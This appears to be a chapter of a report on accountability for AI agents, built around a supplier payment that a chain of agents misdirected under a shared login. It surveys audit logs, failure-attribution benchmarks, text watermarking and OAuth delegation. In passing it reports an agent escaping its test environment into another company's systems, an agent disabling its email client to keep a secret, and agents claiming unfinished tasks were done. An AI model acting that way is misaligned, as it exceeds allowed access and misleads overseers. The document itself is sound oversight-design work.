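Bureaucracies have developed several devices for producing that evidence, and the most familiar is the signature. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic signatures on the records it requires, for example from drug companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can easily move it to another.

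The stated meaning matters because signing as a reviewer makes a person responsible for something different from signing as an author. The svc-finance entry records a time but no person or meaning. An agent could easily add a name and the word "approved", but if it did so on its own, the result would not be a signature under the FDA's definition, because no individual would have adopted it as the binding equivalent of her handwritten signature.

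A countersignature adds a second person, who may answer for the act in place of the first. Under the Belgian constitution, an act of the king takes effect only once a minister countersigns it and so takes responsibility for it. The king himself cannot be held responsible. On the standard view, neither can an AI agent, though for quite different reasons, so this arrangement is perhaps the closest precedent for one. Nobody countersigned the payments agent's change before it took effect.

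As a paper file moves from desk to desk, each official initials and dates it, and a later reader can follow its route. Because the office also keeps the drafts, as Weber described, the reader can compare the text before and after each desk and see where a query became an instruction. The initials themselves prove little more than that the file arrived, since a busy official may initial it without reading it. Dana's task passed through three agents without leaving even a record that it had reached each one.

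Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a risky transaction alone. One clerk might enter a supplier's bank details while another approves payments to that supplier. The finance system can't enforce this rule among people who share the svc-finance account, because it can't tell whether two people acted or one person acted twice. The FDA applies the same idea to electronic signatures. A company must set them up so that anyone trying to use another person's signature would need an accomplice, whereas one person with the password can misuse svc-finance.

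An accounting officer is a named person who is made responsible for an organisation's money before anything has gone wrong. In a British government department this is normally the most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public funds. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer considers improper or wasteful, the officer must ask the minister for a written direction. Once the minister gives it, the officer carries out the order and the minister answers for that decision.

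The administrator who twice warned her manager about svc-finance had no such procedure, so her warnings created no record that responsibility had passed to the manager. No one held a post like the accounting officer's for the payments agent either, so it was nobody's job to object to putting the agent on a shared account.

### Rules that give every user an identity

None of these devices works if people sign in as one another. Regulators have therefore required individual logins in several industries.

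In American healthcare, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers organisations that hold electronic patient data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* requires them to assign a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". They must also record and examine activity in their systems, verify the identity of whoever seeks access, and have a procedure for reaching data in an emergency. The rule allows access by "persons or software programs", so a program can be a legitimate user, but it is less clear whether every program needs its own identifier. In January 2025 the US health department (HHS) proposed stronger requirements in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, but these safeguards still had their old wording in July 2026.

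The FDA is stricter about electronic signatures. Each one belongs to a single person, and the company may never reassign it, even when someone else takes over that person's office, so an old record still identifies who signed it. The company must verify each person's identity before they start using a signature. It must also require at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, unless the signature uses a biometric such as a fingerprint. Its written policies must hold people responsible for actions they start under their signatures. This is similar to the account-holder rule, except that the company must first make it hard for anyone else to use the signature, a protection the subpostmasters in the Horizon case did not have.

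Organisations that handle payment cards follow an industry standard called PCI DSS. It gives every user a unique ID and permits shared credentials only as an exception. WithPCI's *Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials* reproduces the conditions:

- The organisation prevents use of the shared credential except in exceptional circumstances, and only for as long as they last.
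- It documents a business reason, and management explicitly approves.
- It confirms the individual's identity before granting access.
- It can attribute every action to an individual user.

The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body behind the standard, confirms in *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials* that these conditions cover all shared credentials, not only administrators'. If the standard applied to svc-finance, the account would fail at least the last condition, and everyday use by five users is hardly an exception.

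Administrators can share an account and still leave individual trails if they log in under their own names before switching to it, as older guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council describes. The firm's two administrators could start doing this right away. The agents could do it too, but each would first need its own login, and the firm would then have little reason to make them share an account.

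### Why medical staff borrow passwords

People often evade these rules. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, surveyed medical staff in Israel, where regulations require each worker to have a personal login. In 2014 they sent an anonymous four-question questionnaire to people they worked with and to Facebook groups for medical staff. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared a login with them, because asking whether they had shared their own might have made them feel accused.

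Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) had received a colleague's login. The 171 who estimated how often this had happened gave an average of 4.75 times and a maximum of 25. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had received one, compared with 38 of 66 nurses.

The reasons differed sharply by role:

| Group | Had no account but needed the system | Had an account with too few permissions |
|---|---|---|
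| Students | 77% | 56% |
| Everyone except students | 28% | 25% |
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Everyone except interns | 33% | 24% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |
| Everyone except nurses | 61% | 45% |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute this to how the work is organised. Medical students can change department every week, but registering a new user is slow, so they start work before they have an account. When a ward is short of staff, senior doctors give interns and students administrative tasks that their accounts do not permit. Nurses have a defined list of duties, so their permissions are easier to match to their work. They can also pass an unexpected task to a doctor, while a doctor on call at night may have nobody to pass it to.

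The 73.6% figure may not be representative, because only 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey took part, possibly those most interested in the subject. The question covered a whole career, so a senior doctor might have been remembering her time as an intern. The figure therefore does not measure how many people were sharing at any one time or how much work they did under borrowed names. The comparisons of reasons for borrowing a login also seem to include about 275 to 280 people, more than the 220 who had received someone else's login. If people who never borrowed one were counted as having no reason, that would lower the nurses' figures in particular.

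Even so, the true rate is unlikely to be small. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a study of one hospital's records system, most staff denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Interviewees thought people would do it because they were short of time or had no computer at hand. One physician could imagine a busy colleague getting a phone call asking them to approve a drug and telling the caller to "just fix it".

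Patients behave similarly when relatives help to manage their care. Many American health systems let a patient give a relative an official login to her online records, but *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes sign-up procedures so limited or burdensome that patients and relatives work around them. Clinicians and other staff interviewed for *Users' perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* thought official access was right and logging in under another person's name was wrong, but knowing this does little to help people who can't complete the sign-up form.

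Hassidim and colleagues doubt that stricter checks would help. Staff could leave a smart card for the next person, as they now leave a password, and fingerprint readers might drive them back to paper. The researchers suggest letting any user take one action with full permissions, while the system notifies a senior doctor or security officer. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* discusses a related method called "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, which lets users bypass the normal limits in an emergency, but under their own names.

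### Whether the lesson carries over to agents

The survey suggests that people share accounts when the permitted route blocks their work. The same applies to people who set up agents. A new agent, like a student on a one-week rotation, has work to do before anyone has given it an account, which is why Bradshaw's team reused an old account for the purchasing agent. If a firm forbids shared accounts but takes a month to issue new ones, its staff will probably share accounts secretly.

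The nurses' lower figures may be a reason to give agents narrow tasks too. An organization can fairly easily decide in advance what an agent that only matches invoices may do. Dana's assistant agent takes on whatever she asks, so like the interns it will keep running into limits that nobody foresaw. This is only a suggestion, because the survey did not test whether the nurses' duties explain their lower figures.

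There is also better evidence when people borrow a login than when agents share one. A doctor who used a colleague's login can say so, and the colleague may remember whom she gave it to. Investigators can question both. The users of svc-finance include three programs, which may keep no memory of the afternoon in question.

Agents can bypass a barrier without being told to. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agent was responsible. An easier permitted route may make such bypasses less likely, but the firm should also keep other accounts' passwords where its agents cannot reach them.

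The one-off override transfers less well to agents. A doctor uses it sparingly because she knows she will have to explain herself to a senior colleague in the morning. An agent may have no comparable reason to hold back, and a misleading letter might persuade it that an ordinary request is an emergency. A person should therefore grant the agent any extra permission under her own name before it acts. A change to a supplier's bank details can nearly always wait for this approval, even though a patient's treatment may not.

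## Tracing a failure back through a chain of agents

If Dana's firm had given every agent its own account before November, the log would show that the payments agent changed the supplier's bank details. The firm would still have to find out which agent got the details wrong, and when.

An investigator may be unable to trace a failure because the record is incomplete, as in the original example, where nobody kept the messages between the agents. The record may also be complete but so long and hard to follow that the investigator picks the wrong step. Or there may be no decisive step, because several small changes, each reasonable, added up to the harm.

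Computer scientists call the search for the faulty agent and step "failure attribution". Since 2025 they have been trying to automate it with language models.

### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is roughly the earliest mistake that played a decisive part in the failure. According to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), the 126 runs by teams that software assembled automatically average 8.7 steps, and the 58 by systems that people designed by hand average 51.6 steps.

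The original tests asked a language model to read a log and name the agent and the step. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give these results for the benchmark's three methods:

| How the model read the log | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 44.1% | 24.0% |

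The step is harder to find than the agent, partly because a run has more steps than agents. The 12.5% accuracy is hardly better than chance. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking a step at random was right 11.9% of the time on the 126 shorter runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original accuracy on the longer runs was only 8.8%.

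### What changed in 2026

Two methods from 2026 do much better: CoLFA and the method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026).

| Method and model | Shorter runs: agent | Shorter runs: step | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

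Luo and colleagues told their model the correct answer to the task the agents had failed, while Bakish and colleagues did not. The firm would be in the same, easier position as Luo and colleagues' model, because it learns the right bank details as soon as the supplier complains.

Better models explain part of the improvement. Claude Opus 5 finds the right step in 46.4% of the shorter runs by reading only the raw log. The arrangement of the log also matters, especially for older models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps together and changed nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 percentage points, probably because it could already infer most of the structure.

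In the full method, one agent turns the log into a graph that shows what each part of the run took from earlier parts. A second agent starts from a suspicious step and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

CoLFA also works backwards from the final result, but it uses fixed rules to choose which steps the model reads in detail. It follows handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names and quotations that recur in different steps. Leaving out some of the detail seems to help, since accuracy on the step fell by about 7.6 points when Luo and colleagues gave two other models every step in full.

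This approach suits the supplier payment well because it follows strings such as bank account numbers. If the wrong number appears in the payments agent's update and in the message from the other company's agent, but not in the supplier's letter, the error very probably arose at the other company. Most of the benchmark's failures leave a less obvious trail, so the firm might get better results than those in the table.

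Failures in long chains are still difficult to trace. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA, using two non-frontier models, on 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. CoLFA identified the right agent in about half of the runs and the exact step in 21.8% to 23.6%.

Some published scores are far higher, but they come from tests on artificial errors. *Who&When Pro* describes a set of 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. RecordRoute, which ranks steps by patterns of words and letters without using a language model, finds the right step in 90.9% of the set's text-only cases. It finds the right step in only 27.1% of cases in a set of 218 failures that agents produced on their own.

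RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the content words, so it is probably responding to the style of the insertions. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also reports give-away cues in Who&When Pro. The error in Dana's chain arose naturally, so the scores on natural failures are a better guide to what the firm can expect.

### When the record is incomplete

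Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from these logs.

If the firm had kept only its agents' outputs, for instance, the payments agent would appear to have introduced the wrong account number. The message it received would show that it had copied the number accurately.

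Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failures with fuller records. Their best method for reading a fixed record identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the background information about each system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure, raised step accuracy to 33%. The firm could try this with its own agents, but would need the other company's help to rerun the part of the chain where the error probably arose.

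Records also tend to omit blocked actions and human approvals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a run followed the rules or got around them.

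Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how missing information affects a problem very like the supplier payment. They generated 312 artificial runs in which a series of components updates one record. In 216 runs, one component picks a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so every later step works normally, and the mistake shows up only in a final check.

Zhu and Pu tested five language models, which found the original mistake between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time when given the full record. They then cut the record down to the fields that two common software monitoring standards can express directly. The models could still tell almost perfectly that something had gone wrong, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. Hiding which reference each component had chosen reduced this to zero for every model. These runs all follow one artificial pattern, so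 the percentages may not carry over to real systems. Still, a log could prove that the firm paid the wrong account without showing where the account number came from.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs in which the mistake began in different places but the visible records were identical, so the only correct answer was that the origin could not be determined from the evidence. When told to check whether the evidence was sufficient, three of the models named an origin less often, by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. The other two named one every time.

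This is worrying for anyone who has only the svc-finance line. If the firm asks a language model which of the account's five users changed the bank details, it may well get a name and a plausible argument. An administrator could then be accused on evidence no better than the Post Office had for many of its claims about shortfalls.

### Marking each agent's text

Without a record of which agent in a group wrote which part of a text, an investigator may still be able to find out from the text itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues propose a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's writing.

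A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that, together with the preceding few tokens, makes some candidates slightly more likely. If "bill" and "invoice" would both fit a sentence, one agent's key might make "bill" more likely there and "invoice" more likely somewhere else. No reader would notice, but the pattern becomes detectable over a long enough passage.

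An auditor who holds a register of all the keys can later score the text against each one. A single word is too little evidence to identify a key, so she averages the scores over a moving window and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes. She then attributes each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits it best.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to guess from the unmarked text got less than a third right. The marks made no significant difference to performance on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

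Nian and colleagues separately tested whether recovering authorship from the marks helps identify the agent that made the mistake. They removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs. With authorship recovered from the marks, the three original methods identified the agent at fault in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.17% without the marks. This comparison overstates the benefit a little, because a model has little chance of naming the right agent from a log without names. The methods had scored between 35% and 54% with the names in place, so the marks recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy.

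For the supplier payment, the method has more basic problems:

- Every agent has to take part when it writes the text. If the other company doesn't mark its agent's messages, the firm cannot add the marks afterwards.
- Heavy rewriting wears the mark away, and each agent in Dana's chain may have put the request into its own words.
- The method assumes honest agents. Nian and colleagues do not consider someone who removes a mark or forges another agent's.
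- It recovers the order in which agents contributed to the surviving text, which may differ from the order in which they communicated.

Marking text also relies on prose, but the harmful act here was a database entry. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on marking what agents do, points out that marks in the text are largely lost once an agent's decisions become calls to other software. A key marks text by favouring some words over others, and an account number has no synonyms to choose from. Some researchers instead hide marks in an agent's choice of actions. But often only one action is right, and a mark that pushed the payments agent towards a different one would make its work worse.

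### When there is no decisive step

Now suppose that the firm recovers every message and finds this:

- Dana asked for somebody to clear the supplier queries.
- The assistant agent asked the other company's agent to settle supplier 4471's query about its bank details.
- That agent asked the payments agent to make sure the firm's records matched the details on file, and attached an old file.
- The payments agent replaced the details with those in the file.

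Each message is a fairly natural reading of the one before. If any one of them had been worded more carefully, the firm would probably have kept its £40,000, but it would be odd to call one of them *the* error. This is close to what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, and a program that has to name a single step will name one even in a case like this.

Experts disagree about the decisive step even in ordinary failures. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three people with relevant professional experience to go through 289 logs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable. A fuller log would not settle their disagreement, because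 it is about what the agent ought to have done.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated language models by counting reasonable answers as wrong. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers matched the range of expert opinion quite well. They suggest ranking steps by how many experts marked them as mistakes. A firm that wants to repair its system can use such a ranking, since it can fix several weak points at once. The ranking is less useful for dividing the cost of a loss, because a step that all the experts marked is only the most obvious mistake and may not have contributed most to the loss.

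Benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose a fourth agent had the job of checking new bank details against the supplier's letter, and missed the error. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, the decisive step would probably be the original copying mistake. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. The two groups would blame different agents from the same log because they disagree about how far an agent may rely on another agent to catch its mistakes.

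In the actual chain, no agent had that job, so under Chen and colleagues' rule the blame would fall back on whichever agent copied the details. This is a strange result. A check that nobody ordered does not appear in the log as a step, so a firm that builds in no checks would never find that a missing check was the decisive failure.

The error may have begun in the agents' instructions rather than with an agent. *TRACE* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same name, includes a test case about paying suppliers. Agents follow an out-of-date instruction file and send invoices under $50,000 through the ordinary process, although the limit has fallen to $25,000. A $45,000 invoice then goes to the wrong department, and agents at later steps ignore two signs that it still needs approval. Because the agents were working from the instructions they had, it would be more useful for an investigator to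 ask who should have updated the file than to blame the later steps.

### From the faulty agent to a person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents deal with several people who have different authority over them. They ran six agents on two language models for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also reach it by chat or email. The agents had lasting memory, and each could run any command on its own virtual machine and edit its operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

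In one of the eleven cases, a dispute arose over keeping some information confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client altogether. It did not properly check whether this had removed the confidential information.

It is hard to choose one party to hold responsible for this. Whoever wanted the secret kept had pressured the agent, but may not have expected it to disable the email client. The owner may not have known about the dispute, but had given the agent the power to disable the client and no way to delete a message. The agent chose a drastic step that did not clearly achieve anything. On the standard view, however, an agent cannot bear moral responsibility, and Shapira and colleagues use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions. A complete log would identify the command that disabled the client, but it would not settle any of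 these arguments.

Investigators also have reason not to rely on what agents report. In several of the study's cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. If the other company's agent had told the firm that it had verified the bank details, that message would be evidence only that the agent made the claim.

Shapira and colleagues call their work exploratory, and it cannot show how common such failures are. The participants were trying to break the agents, and one success is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. But who should answer for the disabled email client doesn't depend on how often agents do such things.

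The best methods would help Dana's firm decide where to look first. If the firm has the full record of a short chain and the benchmark scores carry over, a program would identify the wrong agent about three times in ten. That is far too often to justify a claim for £40,000 without further evidence. A person could check the program's answer in a few minutes by comparing the messages with the supplier's letter.

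If the check confirms that the other company's agent copied the wrong number, the firm knows what to repair and has a much stronger case against that company. The firm still has to ask whether the developer should have made the agent verify its requests, whether the contract covers the loss, and why its own payments agent accepted the number.

The finance manager had the weakest excuses of anyone involved, because she approved the payments agent without requiring a phone call to the supplier. None of these programs could have identified her, because they select from the agents and steps in the log of the failed run, and she made her decision before that run began.

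## Records that show who acted for whom

Dana's firm cannot recover the messages nobody kept, but it can decide what to record from now on. A better record would show which program changed the supplier's bank details and who had set it to work. It could also help an investigator identify the finance manager who approved the payments agent.

### Six additions to the log

The original entry gives a time, an account, an action and a result. The first thing to add is an identity for the running agent. If the firm runs 20 copies of the payments agent at once, each works from different messages, and an investigator couldn't tell from a shared name which copy acted. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend identifiers that distinguish individual copies. SPIFFE, an existing standard for workload identities, makes this possible. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses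 SPIFFE in production alongside OAuth.

The entry also needs to name the principal for each task, because a register that links the agent only to a department doesn't show whose request the agent was working on at a given time.

Each handover should create a log entry with the sender, recipient, time and message text, under a task number that stays the same throughout the task. If another company involved in the task records the same number, the two companies can match their logs without comparing timestamps.

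The fourth addition is the permission that allowed the agent's action and the person who granted it. Agents often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that a call made this way carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it.

The record should also include approvals and refusals, including attempts that a check blocked. The system should write "none" in the approval field when nobody approved a change. If it leaves the field out, a reader can't tell whether nobody approved the change or the system doesn't record approvals.

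Finally, the firm has to protect the record against alteration. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **None.** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only.** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties each entry to the others.
- **Hash-chained.** Each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short string computed from the entry's contents, so if someone edits an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches.
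- **Signed.** The system adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without trusting the system that produced the log.

Someone who controls the whole system, including its signing key, could still alter an entry and rewrite everything after it. The firm can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to its auditors. But a hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false when the system wrote it. The transactions that Fujitsu's staff inserted into subpostmasters' accounts would have formed a valid chain.

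### The supplier payment with a better log

With these additions, the entry for the change might look like this:

```
time       2026-11-03 14:22:07
action     update_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=success
actor      payments-agent, run 5107
principal  dana  task=T-501  request="clear the backlog of supplier queries"
chain      dana
           > assistant-agent, run 2291
           > correspondence-company agent, their task 88213
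           > payments-agent, run 5107
received   "replace bank details for supplier 4471"
source     letter L-0930, as reported by correspondence company
authority  change_supplier_records, granted 2026-08-12 by finance manager
approval   none    phone_call  none    blocked_attempts  0
previous   7c1e90...    signature  finance-system
```

The investigator could learn almost nothing from the svc-finance line. She now has answers to most of her questions:

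| Question | Answer in the new entry |
|---|---|
| Who or what made the change? | Run 5107 of the payments agent |
| Who asked for it? | Dana started the task, and an outside agent requested the change |
| What did Dana ask for, and how did the task alter? | The entry has her words and the final instruction, and the handover entries have the steps the firm could see |
| Where did the new details come from? | A letter, according to the other company |
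| Did anybody with authority approve the change? | No, the agent relied on a general permission from August |
| Did another company take part? | Yes |

She can open the letter and see that a different supplier wrote it. She has no reason to start with the two administrators. She also has the finance manager's name, which none of the programs for finding faulty steps could have given her.

The entry doesn't show whether Dana's request extended to bank details. That depends on what a clerk at this firm would normally mean by clearing a backlog. The "source" field is only as reliable as the other company's report, so the entry attributes it to that company.

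### How a token carries several names

The finance system can record Dana's name only if it receives the name. The payments agent could state whom it is working for, but it might be wrong. A signed token from a server that the finance system trusts is better evidence.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can swap one token for another. It works like this:

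1. The payments agent sends a request to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The request must include a *subject token*, which identifies the party on whose behalf the agent wants to act. Here that is Dana.
2. The request may also include an *actor token*, which identifies the agent itself.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the arrangement.
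4. If so, it issues a new token for use at the finance system. The token can be short-lived, and in one of the standard's examples it lasts for a minute.

The actor token is optional. Without one, the server can issue only an impersonation token, so the finance system's record will show only Dana. Even with one, the server does not have to issue a token that names both parties.

A token that names both has a subject, `sub`, and an actor, `act`. When a task passes through several agents, the server can put one actor inside another. Dana's chain would look like this:

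```
{
  "aud": "https://finance.firm.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "supplier:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent/5107",
    "act": {
      "sub": "correspondence-company/agent-7",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent/2291" }
    }
  }
}
```

The actors are nested in order, with the current one outermost and the earliest innermost. The basic OAuth standard has no way to chain delegations.

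But under the standard, a system that receives the token must decide access using only the token's main contents and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". The finance system is therefore not allowed to refuse the change because an outside company's agent appears in the middle of the chain. The firm has to make that check one step earlier, when the payments agent asks to exchange the token it received from the other company's agent. At that point the other company's agent is still the current actor, so the authorisation server can refuse the exchange.

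The nested names are also only as reliable as the server that wrote them. The basic format contains no proof that the assistant agent agreed to each handover. Jones and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which servers to trust.

The name in a log can also mislead if a token has been stolen. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copied the payments agent's token could make changes that the log would attribute to the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens tied to a secret key. The agent has to sign each request with that key, so a copied token is useless on its own.

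### How permissions narrow at each handover

A chain of names shows who took part, but it doesn't stop a request about queries from becoming a change of bank details. The usual safeguard is to limit permissions at each handover, so that an agent can pass on some or all of its own permissions but no more.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, gives this a simple mathematical form. If *p*₀ is the original principal and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the agents in order, the authority at the end of the chain is

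authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p*ₖ)

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common", so adding an agent can shrink the result or leave it alone but can never enlarge it. Suppose the permissions in Dana's chain are these:

| | Read supplier records | Answer queries | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other company's agent | Yes | Yes | No |
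| Payments agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| **The chain as a whole** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

The payments agent is allowed to change bank details, but not when it is acting for Dana, who isn't allowed to change them. Under this rule, the finance system would have refused the change and the firm would have kept its £40,000. For the svc-finance account, the system checked only that account's permissions. Besanson calls this authority escalation, which is similar to the confused deputy problem.

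People often ask another department to do something because they can't do it themselves, and strict narrowing would block every such request. When a supplier really has changed banks, someone authorized to change bank details would have to start the change in her own name. This is inconvenient, but for bank details it is roughly what a careful firm would want anyway.

Token exchange allows permissions to be narrowed but doesn't require it. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting what a token permits and how long it lasts, but the server determines what to grant. Two companies' systems may not be able to compare permissions. If one company's token contains `vendor.maintain` and the other's contains `supplier:write`, a program can't tell which is broader unless somebody has defined both. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as one of the main obstacles.

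Permissions can also change during a task. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who lets an agent spend $20,000, then realises she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permissions again at every important action. Token exchange alone wouldn't help the buyer, because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and cancelling the old one need not cancel the new one.

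### The SARC attribution tuple

Besanson also proposes a fixed set of fields, called an attribution tuple, for every action in the record:

| Field | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| The chain of principal and agents | Dana and the three agents, in order |
| The planner, which selected the action | The other company's agent, if it decided that the details should change |
| The executor, which called the tool | The payments agent |
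| The tool | The finance system's update function |
| The authority of the whole chain | Read supplier records |
| The rules checked, with their results | None |

Separating the planner from the executor is useful here because the other company could hardly claim that its agent merely passed on a query if the record showed that the agent chose to replace the details. But the tuple has no field for the letter or for the person who granted the payments agent its permissions, so the firm would need to add both.

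Besanson wants the log to form a tree, with each agent's entries attached to the handover that started its work. If the assistant agent summarised everything the agents below it did as "the agent updated the record", the log might look complete without showing who had decided what.

A simulation tested SARC on a purchasing task in 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. Orders above €50,000 needed approval. When the only control was an audit afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders per run broke this rule, compared with none under SARC. But two simpler systems that checked the rule before each purchase also let none through, so the result supports checking before the action but provides little evidence about the tuple. The checks also worked perfectly in these runs. When Besanson made them miss 10% of violations and fail to run 5% of the time, 3.66 violations per run got through.

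### Why one missing field can matter

Nian and colleagues approach the record from the side of the auditor. They list five things she must be able to establish:

| Dimension | Her question | How the supplier log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records an update but not the old and new account numbers |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a blocked first attempt |
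| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | It has no field for the phone call |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the payments agent but nobody earlier in the chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit old entries |

They argue that all five are necessary, because a system can do well on any four and still fail on the remaining one. They admit they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

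Nian and colleagues give a small theorem for the third dimension. Checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to decide. If a field the rule requires is missing from every entry that could help decide it, the result is always the third. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. If the firm requires a phone call before any change of bank details and its log has no field for phone calls, adding more entries won't show whether anyone followed the rule.

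As stated, the theorem seems slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. Suppose the firm requires both a phone call and a manager's approval for a change. The log has no field for calls but shows that no manager approved. The change broke the rule, even though a required field is missing. The firm can avoid this problem by treating each condition as a separate rule.

This covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "Telephone the supplier first." Nian and colleagues leave rules that can't be checked this way, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify a customer," as an open problem.

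The same difficulty can arise while the agents are still working. The payments agent cannot apply a rule that new details must match the supplier's letter, because it never sees the letter. Besanson proposes checking each rule at the last point in the chain before the action where the necessary information is available. For this rule, that would be the other company's agent.

### How ready existing software is

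Nian and colleagues think that most agent software falls well short of these requirements. They cite an automated scan of six well-known open-source projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scan rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept any input from the language model without checking it.

This is indirect evidence about records, because a system could keep an excellent log of everything a tool did even if the tool dangerously lacked input checks. Several of the six are also research projects, such as a simulation of a small town, and may not resemble what a finance department would buy. Still, the findings show that widely copied agent software often lacks basic protections, and it would be surprising if its logs were much better.

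A program called Aegis provides more direct evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. It sits between the agent and its tools, intercepts each call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It records every decision in a signed, hash-chained entry. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the added delay would be hard to notice.

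Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and some details of the session, not everyone further up the chain of responsibility. In Dana's case, it would have identified the payments agent but could have missed Dana, the assistant agent and the other company. An individual login would therefore have provided most of the information that is easy to capture.

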